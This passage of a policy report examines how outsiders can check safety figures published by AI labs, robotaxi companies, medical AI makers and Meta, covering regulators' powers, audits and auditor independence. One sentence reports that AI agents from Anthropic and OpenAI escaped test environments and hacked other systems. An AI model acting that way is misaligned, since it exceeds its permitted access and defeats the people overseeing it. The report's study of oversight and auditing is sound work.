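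An audit report could also help attackers by showing which kinds of misuse escape detection. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen them. In its trial, Anthropic withheld only categories that described how people got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These made up 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories it reviewed in each study. A misuse audit could likewise publish how many planted cases of each broad type the classifier missed, without revealing their wording.

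### When experts disagree

Experts will disagree about some conversations no matter how carefully the team defines misuse. A question about lock-picking, for example, could come from a burglar or a hobbyist. Reducing the experts' judgments to a majority vote hides how much of the result depends on close calls.

The team can sort misuse cases into "clear" and "borderline" and report both counts. In an invented audit, the earlier sample contains 60 clear cases and 40 borderline ones, and a later sample of the same size contains 55 and 15. Total misuse has fallen by 30%, as the lab claimed, but clear misuse has fallen by only 8%, which could easily be chance. Borderline cases may have fallen because the lab discouraged doubtful requests or because the labellers became more lenient.

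To find out, the team can have new labellers judge both samples again in random order. Pinterest similarly relabels older material under the new definition when its rules change. Relabelling requires keeping the old conversations, which conflicts with deleting them quickly to protect users. A lab could reduce the conflict by storing only the audit sample, encrypted and for a fixed period.

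## Who can check the figures, and with what powers

Most of the records an outside checker needs belong to the company making the claim. Some institutions can force a company to hand over some of them, but often not the ones needed to check a published percentage.

### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles is compulsory, and the agency has enforced it. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports omitted that one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

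But the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues counted 32 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco. At the local human rate of 2.4 per million miles, people would have had that many in about 13 million miles. Cruise's cars were safer than people by this measure only if they drove further than that, but Cruise never released enough mileage data for the researchers to find out.

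Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, place and whether a person supervised the car. They also ask for standard damage codes, one main record per crash and a ban on blacking out an entire crash description. Reporting mileage would do more than the other changes to make crash rates checkable, and it should take little extra work because companies presumably log their mileage already.

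Because of redactions, NHTSA sees more crash data than the public does. Koopman writes that Tesla hides more of its crash data from public view than any other company, which prevents outsiders from checking its safety figures against the federal reports. NHTSA can also demand mileage data when it investigates a possible defect. It had Tesla's mileage in the Autosteer case, but outsiders needed two years to get the same data.

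### Insurance claims as a second record

Insurers keep their own records of crashes, and an injured person has a financial reason to file a claim. A company therefore can't remove a crash from these records by deciding it was too minor to count.

The Swiss Re study of 25.3 million Waymo miles used insurance claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two bodily injury claims where they would have had 26. Because there were only two injury claims, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% reduction is wide, from about 72% to 99%. Employees of Swiss Re and Waymo wrote the study, and Waymo published it. Swiss Re supplied a human baseline that Waymo doesn't control, but the mileage figures came from Waymo.

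Outsiders can also use insurance data to check the claims of a company that doesn't cooperate, though less precisely. Koopman notes that Teslas have an unimpressive record for injury and medical claims in figures that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety publishes by make and model. Those figures combine miles with Full Self-Driving on and off, and they depend on who buys the cars. They are a reason to doubt that Teslas are exceptionally safe to own, but they can't show how the software affects safety.

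### Medical software before and after approval

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company usually has to show test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling diagnostic AI. For moderate-risk software on the 510(k) route, the test may be to run the program on stored images. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence. The FDA can ask for more data in both cases, but the public normally gets only a summary, which the company may write if the device is on the 510(k) route. The FDA could therefore notice that a study had dropped its unreadable photographs, while outside researchers might not.

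The results describe the version the company tested. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then update its software within that plan without a new application. The company tests each change itself, using methods it must describe in the plan.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. It must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, but manufacturers have no general duty to measure accuracy in everyday use. Since February 2026, FDA inspectors have been able to read manufacturers' internal quality audits, which an older rule shielded from them. This access helps the agency check a company's internal controls more than its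 published accuracy figures.

The FDA can act against a false figure on a device's label, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, oversees advertising for most devices. Under a 2016 law, the FDA does not review certain software that advises clinicians if the clinician can independently check the basis for the advice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

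The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

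The auditor's job under the accord is to assess whether the internal controls work, not to check published statistics. If a lab's misuse monitor works as designed, the auditor could approve it without looking at a misleading comparison the lab published, such as one between the share of users flagged one year and the share of messages flagged the next. The controls focus on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations may fall outside the audit entirely.

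The administration's AI task force has also told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). As with crash reports, a rate could be calculated from those reports only if the labs also disclosed how many runs or conversations they had searched.

Before the accord was signed, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by them. Such a body could produce its own figures, but it wouldn't necessarily check the ones that labs publish.

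### Powers that can reach a published number

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. According to a report in The Next Web that month, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets it demand documents, appoint independent experts to test a model and fine a company that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information.

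These powers apply only indirectly to published statistics. If the Commission asked a lab for the data behind a misuse rate, the lab would risk a fine by giving a false answer, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to check percentages in announcements. The Commission's first cases may concern incidents instead. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption protects such tests.

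In the United States, the FTC has the most direct power to challenge a published figure. It can act against deceptive business practices, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent tests had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and that its model had been built for academic writing. The FTC could demand the same kind of evidence from an AI lab that advertised a fall in harmful answers.

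The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in October that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those documents could include the records behind safety statistics, but the reported requests don't single out any published figure, and a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.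 A false score for resistance to bioweapons requests might break the law, but a false figure about responses to suicidal users probably wouldn't. General consumer law is broader, as the Texas attorney general's case against Pieces Technologies showed, but it is usually enforced only after a company has published the figure.

### An audit of Meta's moderation figures

Similar statistics have been audited before. Meta publishes estimates of how often people see posts that break Facebook's and Instagram's rules, and it hired the accounting firm EY to examine the estimates for the last quarter of 2021. In 2022, EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to its stated criteria and that they were fairly stated in all material respects.

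EY's audit of Meta shows that an accounting firm can check figures based on samples of online content. EY used Meta's own criteria, so its conclusion gives readers good reason to trust the calculation, but doesn't establish that Meta defined hate speech sensibly or that another company's figures would be comparable. Meta also volunteered for the audit, which covered only one quarter.

Under its Digital Services Act, the EU has since required yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. These audits cover the companies' legal duties, including their transparency reports. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also can't sell the company other services related to the audit in the year before or after it. The company must publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

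### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

The five checks in this table give the company being checked very different amounts of influence.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who controls publication | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance institute's study of Waymo | Insurers, through the institute | The institute | The institute | Redacted public crash reports and Waymo's mileage totals |
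| Swiss Re study of Waymo | Waymo and Swiss Re, as the researchers' employers | The two companies | The two companies | Insurance claims and Waymo's mileage |
| EY's audit of Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta's internal records |
| Audit under the White House accord | The AI lab | The AI lab | Reports go to a board committee | Depends on the contract |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Documents and model access that it can demand |

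The insurance institute had the most freedom but some of the poorest data, while EY had some of the best data but the least freedom. Only the Commission is both independent of the company and entitled to see its records, and it has had that right over AI labs for just four months.

The accord leaves most of these questions to the labs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and still meet the commitment. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for companies that sell audits and would gain from a larger market for accredited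 audits, but the accord does leave the gap they describe.

Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays. Suppose a lab's figure is misleading, and any one auditor has a 30% chance of approving it. If the lab can quietly approach three auditors and hire whichever seems most favourable, the chance that at least one approves rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³). To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accountants of American public companies. A public body could go further by assigning the auditors itself and paying them with fees collected from all the labs.

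Existing independence standards may not go far enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions don't cover recent jobs at a lab, past consulting or pending job offers, and that they allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter disclosure could fix much of that. Bak-Coleman also warns that an evaluator may soften its findings because it wants access to the next model, which is harder to fix. Even the insurance institute has a mild version of this problem, since it couldn't repeat its study if Waymo stopped publishing its mileage.

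Evaluators can also face suspicion of bias against the labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on the dangers of AI. Such ties don't make an auditor's results wrong, but they are a good reason to set the audit plan in advance and let a second team with different ties examine the same records.

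### The case against compulsory checking

The most practical objection is cost. At $100 an hour, the 4,900 hours of reading in the simplest misuse audit would cost about $490,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a small start-up might not be able to. Desai, who favours stronger standards, warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. Regulators could limit the burden by exempting small companies or requiring a full audit only when a company uses a safety figure to sell its product.

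However, auditing only the companies that publish figures would reward companies for not publishing. Waymo already has this problem, because critics can calculate and attack its crash rate while its competitors' rates remain unknown. Requiring every large operator to report the same basic counts and exposure would remove the advantage of withholding them.

Companies may fear that regulators will punish them for whatever they disclose, which would give them one more reason to search less for problems. Regulators can penalise missing or false reports instead, as NHTSA did with Cruise. Brundage and colleagues also suggest legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided the auditors follow established good practice.

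Companies may want to keep even totals confidential. Monthly mileage could reveal where a robotaxi company plans to expand, but publishing it a few months late would remove most of its value to competitors. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city and continues to operate.

A weak audit could also do harm by making a poor figure look trustworthy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so audits can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. If a lab replaced its misuse classifier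 a week after an audit, it could no longer cite the audit to support its next misuse rate.
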